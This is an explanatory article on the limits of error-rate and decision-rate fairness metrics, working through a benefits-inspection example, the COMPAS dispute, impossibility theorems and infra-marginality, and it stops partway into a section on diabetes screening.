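# The limits of error-rate and decision-rate metrics as measures of algorithmic fairness

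## What error-rate and decision-rate metrics measure

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on when computer systems treat people or groups unjustly. It spans computer science, statistics, economics, law and philosophy, and much of it concerns systems that score people. A welfare office scores claimants by their chance of an overpayment and sends inspectors to those with the highest scores. Courts score defendants by their chance of a new arrest, and banks score borrowers by their chance of default. These are all allocation algorithms, meaning systems whose scores help decide who receives a benefit, a burden or an inspection.

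Journalists, regulators and researchers often check algorithmic decision systems by comparing a few percentages between groups, usually racial groups or men and women. Error rates measure how often the system flags people it should have left alone, or misses people it should have flagged. Decision rates measure how often the decision goes in people's favour. Both are easy to compute, because an auditor needs only the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group, not the inner workings of a proprietary system. Whether a gap between groups on any of these percentages is unfair has long been disputed, in good part because people use different percentages, or use the same one for different purposes.

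### From scores to decisions

A risk score estimates the chance that a person has or will have some outcome. Developers usually build one from past records. Each record holds facts about a person, such as age, income and earlier convictions, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. The label might be rearrest within two years or the cost of a patient's care. A learning program looks for the pattern that best connects the facts to the label, then uses that pattern to score new people. Auditors later judge the algorithm against the same kind of label.

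A risk score has no effect until someone uses it to decide how to act. A common way to do this is a threshold rule, which flags everyone whose estimated risk reaches a single cut-off, whatever their group. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, justifies this rule using decision theory. Given a loss for each kind of mistake, the rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a cut-off on the risk score. The cut-off rises as needless flags become worse relative to misses. For example, a cut-off of 0.3 suits an agency for which a missed case is 7/3 as bad as a needless inspection.

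Suppose a benefits agency inspects everyone whose risk score for an overpayment is 0.3 or higher. It serves two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have a score of 0.4 and 500 have a score of 0.1. In group B, 200 people have a score of 0.4 and 800 have a score of 0.1. Assume the scores are exactly right, so that 40 of every 100 people with a score of 0.4 have an overpayment. The agency then inspects 500 people in group A and finds 200 overpayments, and inspects 200 people in group B and finds 80. It misses 50 overpayments in group A and 80 in group B.

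| | Group A, inspected | Group A, left alone | Group B, inspected | Group B, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 200 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| No overpayment | 300 | 450 | 120 | 720 |

A two-by-two table sets decisions against outcomes for each group, and nearly every metric in the literature is a ratio computed from its cells. Statisticians call inspected people with an overpayment true positives (TP) and inspected people without one false positives (FP). People who were not inspected are false negatives (FN) if they have an overpayment and true negatives (TN) if they do not. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the person.

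### The metrics

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 25% | 16% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 14.3% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It describes the people, or at least the records about them, and does not depend on the agency's decisions. The two error rates measure how often the agency makes the wrong decision among people with the same outcome. In group A, the agency inspects 300 of the 750 people with nothing wrong, so the false positive rate is 40%. Precision is the share of inspected people who turn out to have an overpayment. An honest claimant has reason to care about the false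 positive rate, while an inspector planning the week's visits cares about precision. The inspector has only the score to go on when deciding, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

Fairness metrics compare these quantities between groups. Demographic parity holds when the same share of each group receives the decision, written Pr(flag | A) = Pr(flag | B). The agency flags 50% of A and 20% of B, so it fails this test. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, which here gives 20/50, or 0.4. The "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact (practices that weigh more heavily on one group, whatever the intent) sets the minimum ratio at 0.8. The ratio suits jobs and loans, where being selected is a benefit. If being left alone is the favourable decision, the selection rates become 50% for A and 80% for B, the ratio is 0.625, and the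 disadvantaged group changes from B to A. An auditor therefore has to settle which decision counts as selection before interpreting the ratio.

Demographic parity ignores the label. An agency that knew who had overpayments and inspected exactly those people would inspect 25% of A and 16% of B, and so would fail to meet parity. A careless decision-maker can also meet it. Barocas and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies parity, but the people it chose carelessly then do worse on the job, which gives their group a poor track record.

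Equalised odds uses the outcome label and requires both error rates to be equal across groups, so that Pr(flag | outcome, A) = Pr(flag | outcome, B) and Pr(flag | no outcome, A) = Pr(flag | no outcome, B). The agency meets neither condition. Honest people in group A are needlessly inspected at nearly three times the rate of those in group B, while overpayments in group B go unnoticed two and a half times as often as in group A. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates, which here are 80% for group A and 50% for group B. It is best suited to decisions that grant a benefit. If the outcome is "will repay" and the decision is a loan, it means that creditworthy people have the same chance of credit in each group. With inspections, the outcome is the bad one, so the matching protection for blameless people is an equal false positive rate. Barocas and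 colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

Two other conditions compare outcomes among people who received the same decision or score. Predictive parity holds when precision is equal across groups, Pr(outcome | flag, A) = Pr(outcome | flag, B), and the agency satisfies it exactly, at 40%. ("Balance for the positive class" belongs with the error rates, since it holds when people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.) Calibration within groups holds when, in every group, people with a given score have the outcome at a frequency equal to that score, Pr(outcome | score = r, A) = Pr(outcome | score = r, B) = r. The agency satisfies this too, because the example assumed it. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Fleisher prefers a weaker version, in which the frequency at each score must match between groups but need not equal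 the score. Only the weaker version makes sense for a scale that runs from 1 to 10. Satisfying either version is not much of an achievement, because ordinary training tends to produce approximate calibration with no special effort, provided the data contain some information about group membership.

The agency's decisions therefore satisfy predictive parity and calibration but not demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, so both its critics and its defenders can cite correct figures.

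### The COMPAS dispute

On 23 May 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which described software used across the United States to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". The software was COMPAS, a set of risk scales that the company Northpointe sold to courts and corrections agencies.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Through a public records request the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 with a score from before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". The reporters treated everything above "Low" as a flag, since the company's own guide said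 that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. Their label was a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For 7,214 people they had enough follow-up to fill in a table. The black and white defendants among them came out like this (the base rates follow from the counts):

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
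| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. White defendants who did have a new arrest were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have received a low one. Precision was similar for the two groups. The pattern is the same as in groups A and B, though the real data are noisier.

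Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and names the company's preferred standards in its subtitle, "accuracy equity and predictive parity". The company also complained that the reporters had neglected the difference in base rates. The reporters replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they had allowed for it. After they adjusted for criminal history, later arrests, age and gender, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

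One argument in that reply is wrong. The reporters divided the true positive rate by the false positive rate to get a likelihood ratio, which was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. They concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. Their own table shows the opposite, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63% of higher-scoring black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how far a flag should shift the estimated risk from the group's base rate, which was higher for black defendants. Similarly, groups A and B have likelihood ratios of 2 and 3.5, but an inspected person in either group has a 40% chance of an overpayment.

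Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Fleisher cites it as the company's reply, but none of the three gave an affiliation with Northpointe, and they wrote that they were not advocating COMPAS. They reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and found that rearrest rates rose with the risk category in much the same way for both races: 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low category, 53% and 56% in the medium one, and 73% and 75% in the high one. They also computed the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, which was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants (guessing would give 0.5). Once they accounted for the score, race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. This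 last check is close to a test that psychometricians devised for educational exams in the 1960s, and Flores and colleagues criticised the reporters for not knowing that such standards existed.

Some of their objections are weaker than others. They objected to lumping medium and high scores together, but when ProPublica counted only "High" scores as flags, the ratio between the false positive rates grew to three to one. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people under supervision after a conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial. If that is right, it is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scale before trial, as of the journalists. They acknowledge that arrest was the only outcome they had and that no journal had yet reviewed the paper.

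The data also had a flaw that neither side caught at the time. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters made an error in assembling the two-year file and included too many reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error distorts precision, which depends on that rate. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so the headline finding about error rates still holds.

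The dispute was only partly about facts. In an October piece for The Washington Post (2016), outside researchers argued that it centered on what it means for an algorithm to be fair. They noted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy while upholding the use of COMPAS in sentencing. ProPublica's own *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* later reported proofs that a score could not meet both sides' definitions of fairness if base rates differed.

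### The case for equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and made the most influential argument for them. They pointed out that equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, always allows a perfect predictor, so it becomes easier to satisfy as prediction improves. It also shifts some of the burden of poor prediction to the decision-maker. A profit-maximising lender that predicts poorly for a small group can turn most of its members down, and has little reason to do better. If the lender must equalise error rates, its poor predictions reduce its profit, which gives it a reason to spend money on better data. Barocas and colleagues similarly defend the metric as a way of asking who bears the burden of misclassification.

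The paper proposes leaving the trained system as it is and adjusting its output with a different cut-off for each group, plus a lottery where cut-offs alone cannot equalise the rates. If a missed overpayment costs the inspection agency 7/3 as much as a needless inspection, the best rule under equalised odds is to inspect each person in group A at risk 0.4 with a probability of 25/34, about 74%, and nobody in that group at risk 0.1. In group B, the agency inspects everyone at risk 0.4 and 3 in every 17 people at risk 0.1, chosen by lottery. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 29.4% and a true positive rate of 58.8%.

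With the adjustment, the agency makes about 709 inspections instead of 700 and finds about 241 overpayments instead of 280. It passes over some 132 people in group A whose risk is 0.4 and inspects some 141 in group B whose risk is 0.1. Precision, which was equal in the two groups before, is now 40% in A and under 28% in B. Hardt and colleagues described their approach as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision maker. That seems about right for loans but only partly right for inspections, because about 127 more people in group B with nothing wrong are inspected. Hardt and colleagues advised using the adjustment only once better features and more data were no longer an option.

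"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares lending rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, four racial groups and a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds was expensive because it requires the lender's predictions for every group to be as inaccurate as those for the group it predicts worst.

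Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge that their metrics are "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and group, and not on what the features mean or how the prediction was made. To show how much this leaves out, they constructed two imaginary worlds in which outcome, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution. In the first, the most accurate score combines a genuine signal, such as financial activity, with a person's group or a stand-in for it, such as the language the family speaks at home. That looks like profiling. In the second, the most accurate score is wealth, which alone determines repayment, and group matters only because the groups differ in wealth. Any oblivious test must give the same result in both worlds, and both scores violate equalised odds. Correcting the scores to satisfy equalised odds removes the profiling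 in the first world but introduces an adjustment by group in the second.

### Four uses of a metric

Someone can accept all of this and still think the metrics are worth computing, because people use them for different purposes. Fleisher distinguishes several, four of which matter for what follows.

One use of these metrics is to define fairness, so that a system is fair exactly when the chosen rates match. Computer science papers often use them this way, and Fleisher mentions three surveys that list eleven, twenty and twenty-one candidate definitions. Of the four uses, this is the easiest to refute, because one clear case of a fair system with unequal rates, or of an unfair system with equal rates, is enough.

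A weaker claim is that equal rates are necessary for fairness but don't guarantee it, so a gap proves unfairness. Fleisher attributes this view to Angwin and colleagues, and it fits their inference from unequal error rates to "biased". A fair system with unequal rates would be a counterexample to this view, whereas an unfair system with equal rates is consistent with it. The impossibility proofs are also a partial objection, because if no realistic system can satisfy two metrics together, they cannot both be necessary for fairness unless no realistic system can be fair.

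Engineers use metrics as design constraints. They either set the learning program to find the most accurate system with equal rates or adjust the output afterwards, as in the agency's lottery. Fleisher takes this practice to assume that equal rates are sufficient for fairness. A designer who certifies the result as fair does assume that, but another might hold only that equalising the rates does more good than harm in a particular setting. Fair systems with unequal rates are not counterexamples to that weaker view, but the 39 overpayments that the agency no longer finds and the extra visits to blameless people in group B count against it if nothing better comes of them.

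The most modest use of these metrics is as a warning sign. Hardt and colleagues end with this use, under the heading "Measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", where they treat a violation as a potential concern that needs scrutiny but proves nothing by itself. Fleisher similarly holds that metrics supply evidence that other facts can override. A warning sign can be useful despite any number of odd counterexamples, but not if it appears about as often in fair systems as in unfair ones. The agency's gap of 40% against 14.3% appeared with accurate scores and one cut-off for everybody, because the two groups had different numbers of people at each level of risk. If most gaps in real audits arise this way, an auditor who finds one has learned little, and needs to know how risk is distributed in each group and how the agency came to record the overpayments.

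## Proofs that the metrics cannot all be satisfied together

The benefits agency had equal precision in its two groups but unequal error rates. It could not equalise the error rates while keeping precision equal unless it avoided needless inspections altogether. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for yes-or-no decisions with some short algebra, and other researchers have since proved many similar results. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already defined fairness for educational and employment tests in several ways and found that the definitions could not all hold at once, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

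### Why equal precision brings unequal error rates

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The algorithm flags a share 1 − FNR of the pN people who have the outcome, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Precision, which Chouldechova calls positive predictive value or PPV, determines how many mistaken flags come with them, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV for each correct one. At 40% precision that is 1.5 mistaken flags per correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

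FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group. Both groups in the example fit the equation:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.333 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Group B | 0.190 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 14.3% |

The precision factor is the same in both rows, so the difference in odds must produce a difference in error rates. If the agency keeps precision at 40% and finds 80% of the overpayments in group B, as it does in group A, the false positive rate in B rises to 22.9%, still far below the 40% in A. To raise it to 40% at the same precision, the agency would have to find 140% of the overpayments in B, which is impossible.

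Chouldechova's statement of the result omits an exception that the equation allows. If precision is 100%, no one is flagged by mistake, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their odds, and the agency can miss the same share of overpayments in each. Few agencies have perfect precision. The conflict also depends on defining the false positive rate correctly. At one point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake. That share is 1 − PPV, which predictive parity already equalises, so under that definition there would be no conflict.

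In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so the odds of rearrest were about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Their false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high even if precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups. The data file included too many reoffenders, but this doesn't change the odds ratio if it overstated their number by the same proportion in both groups. The actual ratio of false positive rates was 1.9, so unequal base rates account for most of the gap.

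Chouldechova then considered who is harmed by the difference in error rates. Suppose a sentencing policy adds the same extra penalty for everyone above the cut-off. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups differ by the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra ten months, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who did not. If a high score brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would benefit black defendants.

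### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied the score itself in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome and among people without it. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the known facts determine each person's outcome.

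If a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, it can also be balanced between them only if it predicts perfectly. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. When a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. The equation then has to hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that the score classifies everyone correctly. In the agency's case, x is 0.22 in group A and 0.14 in group B, so claimants without the outcome have an average score about one and a half times as high in A as in B.

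If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but those scores don't help the agency decide whom to inspect. The other exception, perfect prediction, is hard to reach by collecting more records. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the scorer already knows how often people with each set of features have the outcome, so only new features could help. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, as Raghavan (2024) points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to it.

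### Demographic parity against the other criteria

A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If an algorithm satisfies equalised odds, the selection rates of two groups therefore differ by the gap in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case being flagged carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a hypothetical bank, where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay their mortgages on time. A classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced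 workers and 34% of the young ones. If the bank instead selects 30% of each group and keeps both true positive rates at 70%, the false positive rates become 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

Earlier authors had already proved this incompatibility. Bargh and colleagues add a warning for Dutch auditors about a check recommended by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is whether the people a risk profile selects resemble the population. They show that this check is equivalent to demographic parity. Auditors like it because it needs no outcome data, but a system can pass it with very unequal error rates or fail it with equal ones. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise auditors to examine base rates before interpreting the result.

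McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, used the same equation to show that equalised odds narrows the gap in decisions. If base rates differ and the algorithm is better than chance but not perfect, the gap in selection rates must be smaller than the gap in base rates. The agency's lottery, with a true positive rate of 58.8% and a false positive rate of 29.4%, inspects 36.8% of group A and 34.1% of group B, a gap of 2.6 points compared with 9 points in overpayments. Someone who accepts equalised odds but rejects quotas because they override real differences between groups has therefore accepted part of the effect they object to. The single cut-off instead exaggerated the difference, with a gap of 30 points in inspections.

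The third conflict is between demographic parity and calibration. The average of a calibrated score in each group is that group's base rate, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in two groups whose base rates differ. Smola and Smola combine the three conflicts and prove that, when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score fully meets any two of the conditions.

They also prove, more broadly, that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair. If the data of the two groups differ at all, some comparison not on the list will show a gap. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because any difference between the groups, even one in average age, counts as a potential violation in the proof. On the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria left only a difference too small to measure.

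### Three conclusions people draw

A score cannot be both calibrated and balanced when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. The proof does not determine which of these four conditions to give up.

The proofs show that certain rates cannot all match. Concluding that fairness itself is impossible takes the further premise that fairness requires all of them to match, and people dispute that premise. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they note that, outside narrow cases, any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias, although they decline to recommend a criterion. Raghavan draws a practical version of it, that every realistic algorithm would fail some part of a standard set of tests meant as a minimum for all algorithms. Green and Hu seem right to object, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes,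 that to call a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

Others conclude that designers must choose among the metrics. Smola and Smola suggest choosing according to the setting, so courts might prioritize error rates and employers might prioritize selection rates. On this view, Northpointe chose to favor predictive parity and owed people a reason for that choice.

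Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, lean towards a different conclusion, that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. They find equalised odds misleading, because whether a prediction is fair depends on the kind of information it uses. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues by thought experiment that most of the criteria are not requirements. If that is right, there is no dilemma, because a designer can drop the criteria that fairness does not require.

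One can also try to change the base rates. Bargh and colleagues would have governments address the causes of the differences, which would involve more people than the algorithm's developers. The algorithm itself may also affect the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption, common to the proofs, that people behave the same whatever the classifier does. If claimants report their income more carefully when they expect an inspection, the agency's rule partly determines the base rates, and some rules might bring them closer together.

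### How much room approximation leaves

In practice, rates do not need to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered approximate equality, and proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this result. It reports that, with a small margin of error, many models have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and precision in both groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

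The two results are compatible, because "nearly" can cover a wide range. Suppose the agency could find 90% of overpayments while needlessly inspecting 2% of honest claimants, in both groups. Precision would be 94% in A and 90% in B, and a regulator might well ignore the difference. With the lottery's much weaker predictions, equal error rates gave precision of 40% in A and under 28% in B. The room for compromise depends on how well the algorithm predicts. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) search for the adjustment that comes closest to satisfying demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, and report little loss of performance in their experiments.

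*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives the exact trade-off between a score's miscalibration between groups and its imbalance between groups among people with the same outcome. The result applies when the outcome is yes or no and the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. The sum of the two, with more weight on scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented, equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between group A's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. The agency's score has a mean squared error of 0.1425, and group A makes up 61% of claimants with an overpayment and 47% of the rest, so the total is about 0.02. All of it is imbalance, because the scores are calibrated in each group.

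Better prediction shrinks this total, whereas an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move it from one kind of unfairness to another. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, the methods that improved one metric tended to worsen another and raise the total. The identity is a limited guide to policy because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in it and because, as Elzayn and Goldin stress, it is descriptive and does not show which kind of unfairness is worse.

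They also show that the impossibility partly depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose overpayments are spread evenly between €0 and €1,000, and the agency can tell only whether each is above €500. It predicts €750 for those above and €250 for those below. Group A makes up nine-tenths of the people above €500, group B makes up nine-tenths of those below, and within each half of the range, group is unrelated to amount. The predictions are then calibrated in each group, and people who owe the same amount get the same prediction, even though group A owes more on average and the predictions are far from perfect.

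### Weaker criteria

Philosophers have tried loosening the criteria instead. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep equalised odds, meaning equal average scores among people with the same outcome, and ask how far calibration must be weakened to be compatible with it. Two earlier attempts to weaken calibration had failed. One required only that the gap between average score and base rate be the same in every group, and it conflicts with equalised odds in the same cases as calibration does. In the other, which Fleisher prefers, a score must mean the same in each group but need not be accurate. For yes-or-no predictions, this version also conflicts with equalised odds unless every prediction is wrong.

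Nielsen and Stewart's replacement, Spanning, requires that each group's base rate lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest score in the group. An algorithm fails if it gives everyone in a group a score of at least 0.5 when only 40% of them have the outcome. Calibration implies Spanning, and Spanning is compatible with equalised odds. In one of their examples, one group has three people and the other has four, and two people in each group have the outcome. The algorithm flags one person with the outcome in each group and nobody else. The base rates differ, but both groups have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero.

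Spanning, however, is a very weak condition. Any yes-or-no rule that flags some but not all members of each group satisfies it. Nielsen and Stewart admit that it is easy to satisfy, but reply that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and equalised odds without knowing the outcomes. That is true of exact equality, but in large groups a coin toss for each claimant satisfies Spanning and comes very close to equalised odds. They offer Spanning only as a necessary condition, and it is hard to see what an auditor would learn from it.

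Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, revises both equalised odds and predictive parity with matching, a method from causal research that compares people in one group with similar people in the other. Beigang argues that the revised criteria no longer conflict. The agency's figures suggest how that could happen. If an auditor pairs each claimant in group A with a claimant in group B who has the same risk score, and leaves out everyone without a partner, each group has 200 people with a score of 0.4 and 500 with a score of 0.1. The base rates are then equal, and the false positive rate is 21% in both groups. But the result depends on what the auditor matches on. Matching on the agency's own risk score guarantees that any single cut-off will pass, but matching on income or household size might not.

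Raghavan describes ways of splitting the decision into stages. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that applying a cut-off to a calibrated score can produce decisions with equal error rates across groups. This does not contradict Chouldechova's result, because a calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups at a given cut-off. Other researchers let the algorithm pass some cases to a person, so that the base rates are equal among the cases it keeps. The theorem then no longer applies to the algorithm's own decisions, though it still applies to the process as a whole.

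Requirements can be proved incompatible even if none of them is worth meeting. If a law told the agency to inspect the same share of claimants from every postal district, one could prove that the law conflicts with equal error rates across districts, but the proof would not show whether either was worth having. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Whether a gap in false positive rates wrongs anyone depends on how the gap arose and on what being flagged does to a person.

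## Statistical analysis of why one cut-off yields unequal error rates

The benefits agency used one cut-off for everybody and its scores were exactly right, yet its error rates differed between the groups. Economists and statisticians call the reason infra-marginality. A marginal person's risk is close to the cut-off, so decisions about marginal people show where the cut-off is. Error rates and decision rates also count people whose risk is further from the cut-off, and the number of such people can differ greatly between groups.

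### Where the gap comes from

In both groups, honest claimants with a score of 0.4 get a visit and those with a score of 0.1 do not. But 300 of the 750 honest people in group A have the higher score, compared with 120 of the 840 in group B, so the false positive rates are 40% and 14.3%. The false negative rates also differ because people with a score of 0.1 account for half of the overpayments in group B but only a fifth of those in group A.

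Adding people far below the cut-off can change these rates without any change in how the agency treats anyone. Suppose 1,350 more people in group A start claiming a simple benefit, none of them has any chance of an overpayment, and the agency does not visit them. Group A's false positive rate falls to 300 in 2,100, or 14.3%, the same as group B's, even though the same 300 honest people in group A still get visits.

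Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, describes a county where police arrest Black residents far more often for minor offences, so the courts score many additional low-risk Black defendants. These additional defendants lower the false positive rate for Black defendants and can make it equal to the rate for white defendants. An auditor who looked only at error rates would think this county fairer than one with better policing.

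Camp also proves that such gaps must occur under two conditions. First, a given score must mean the same in both groups, and outcomes must be more frequent at higher scores. Second, the scores must have a "monotone likelihood ratio", which means that one group's share of the people at each score never falls as the score rises. The agency's scores meet the second condition, since group A makes up 38% of the people at 0.1 and 71% of those at 0.4. When both conditions hold, any cut-off that flags some people and not others gives the group with the higher base rate a higher selection rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. That group's precision is at least as high as the other group's.

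The gaps also have a minimum size. Either the ratio between the two groups' false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio between their base rates, or the ratio between their false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio between their shares of people without the outcome. If the base rates are 60% and 40%, one of the two error rates must be at least 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other, wherever the cut-off lies. Under the guidelines in some popular auditing toolkits, such ratios should stay between 80% and 125%, so no score that meets Camp's conditions could pass for those two groups.

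Camp checked the conditions on the COMPAS data and found that they held approximately, so the difference in base rates made some gap of the kind ProPublica reported unavoidable. This does not show that the software is fair, because the arrest records behind the base rates may be skewed. Camp warns against using the theorem to predict how large a gap should be or to excuse not checking an algorithm for harm.

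### What it costs to equalise the rates

The agency can equalise its false positive rates by raising group B's to 40%, which means inspecting 336 honest people in that group instead of 120. Everyone in B with a score of 0.4 already gets a visit, so the additional 216 must come from those with a score of 0.1. Nine in ten of the people with that score are honest, so the agency must visit 240 more people, chosen by lottery from the 800 who have it. These visits uncover 24 overpayments. Precision in group B falls from 40% to about 24%, and nobody in group A is better off.

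The agency could instead lower group A's rate to 14.3% by visiting only about 179 of the 500 people in that group with a score of 0.4. The last row of the table adds up the agency's mistakes, counting each missed overpayment as 7/3 needless visits, the weighting that gives the cut-off of 0.3.

| | One cut-off | Raise B's rate | Lower A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 40% and 14.3% | 40% and 40% | 14.3% and 14.3% |
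| People inspected | 700 | 940 | 379 |
| Overpayments found, of 410 | 280 | 304 | 151 |
| Honest people inspected | 420 | 636 | 227 |
| Precision, A and B | 40% and 40% | 40% and 23.6% | 40% and 40% |
| Total cost of mistakes | 723 | 883 | 830 |

Both changes cost more than the single cut-off, but they burden different people. Raising B's rate only increases the number of honest people inspected. Lowering A's rate spares 193 honest people an inspection but leaves 129 overpayments undetected, at public expense. Someone who thinks the agency gives too little weight to the distress of an inspection could reasonably prefer lowering A's rate, though raising the cut-off for both groups would address that concern more directly.

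### Screening for diabetes

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case against enforcing these metrics. In an early version with the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) mostly defended treating people of similar risk alike. The later paper adds proofs and has more on cases where people disagree about the goal.

The paper's examples include diabetes screening. A blood test takes time and causes discomfort, but it benefits patients who are ill and can start treatment early. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2%. Medical researchers have suggested a cut-off of 1.5%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults in a national health survey. About 11% of the Asian Americans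 and 9% of the white Americans had diabetes.

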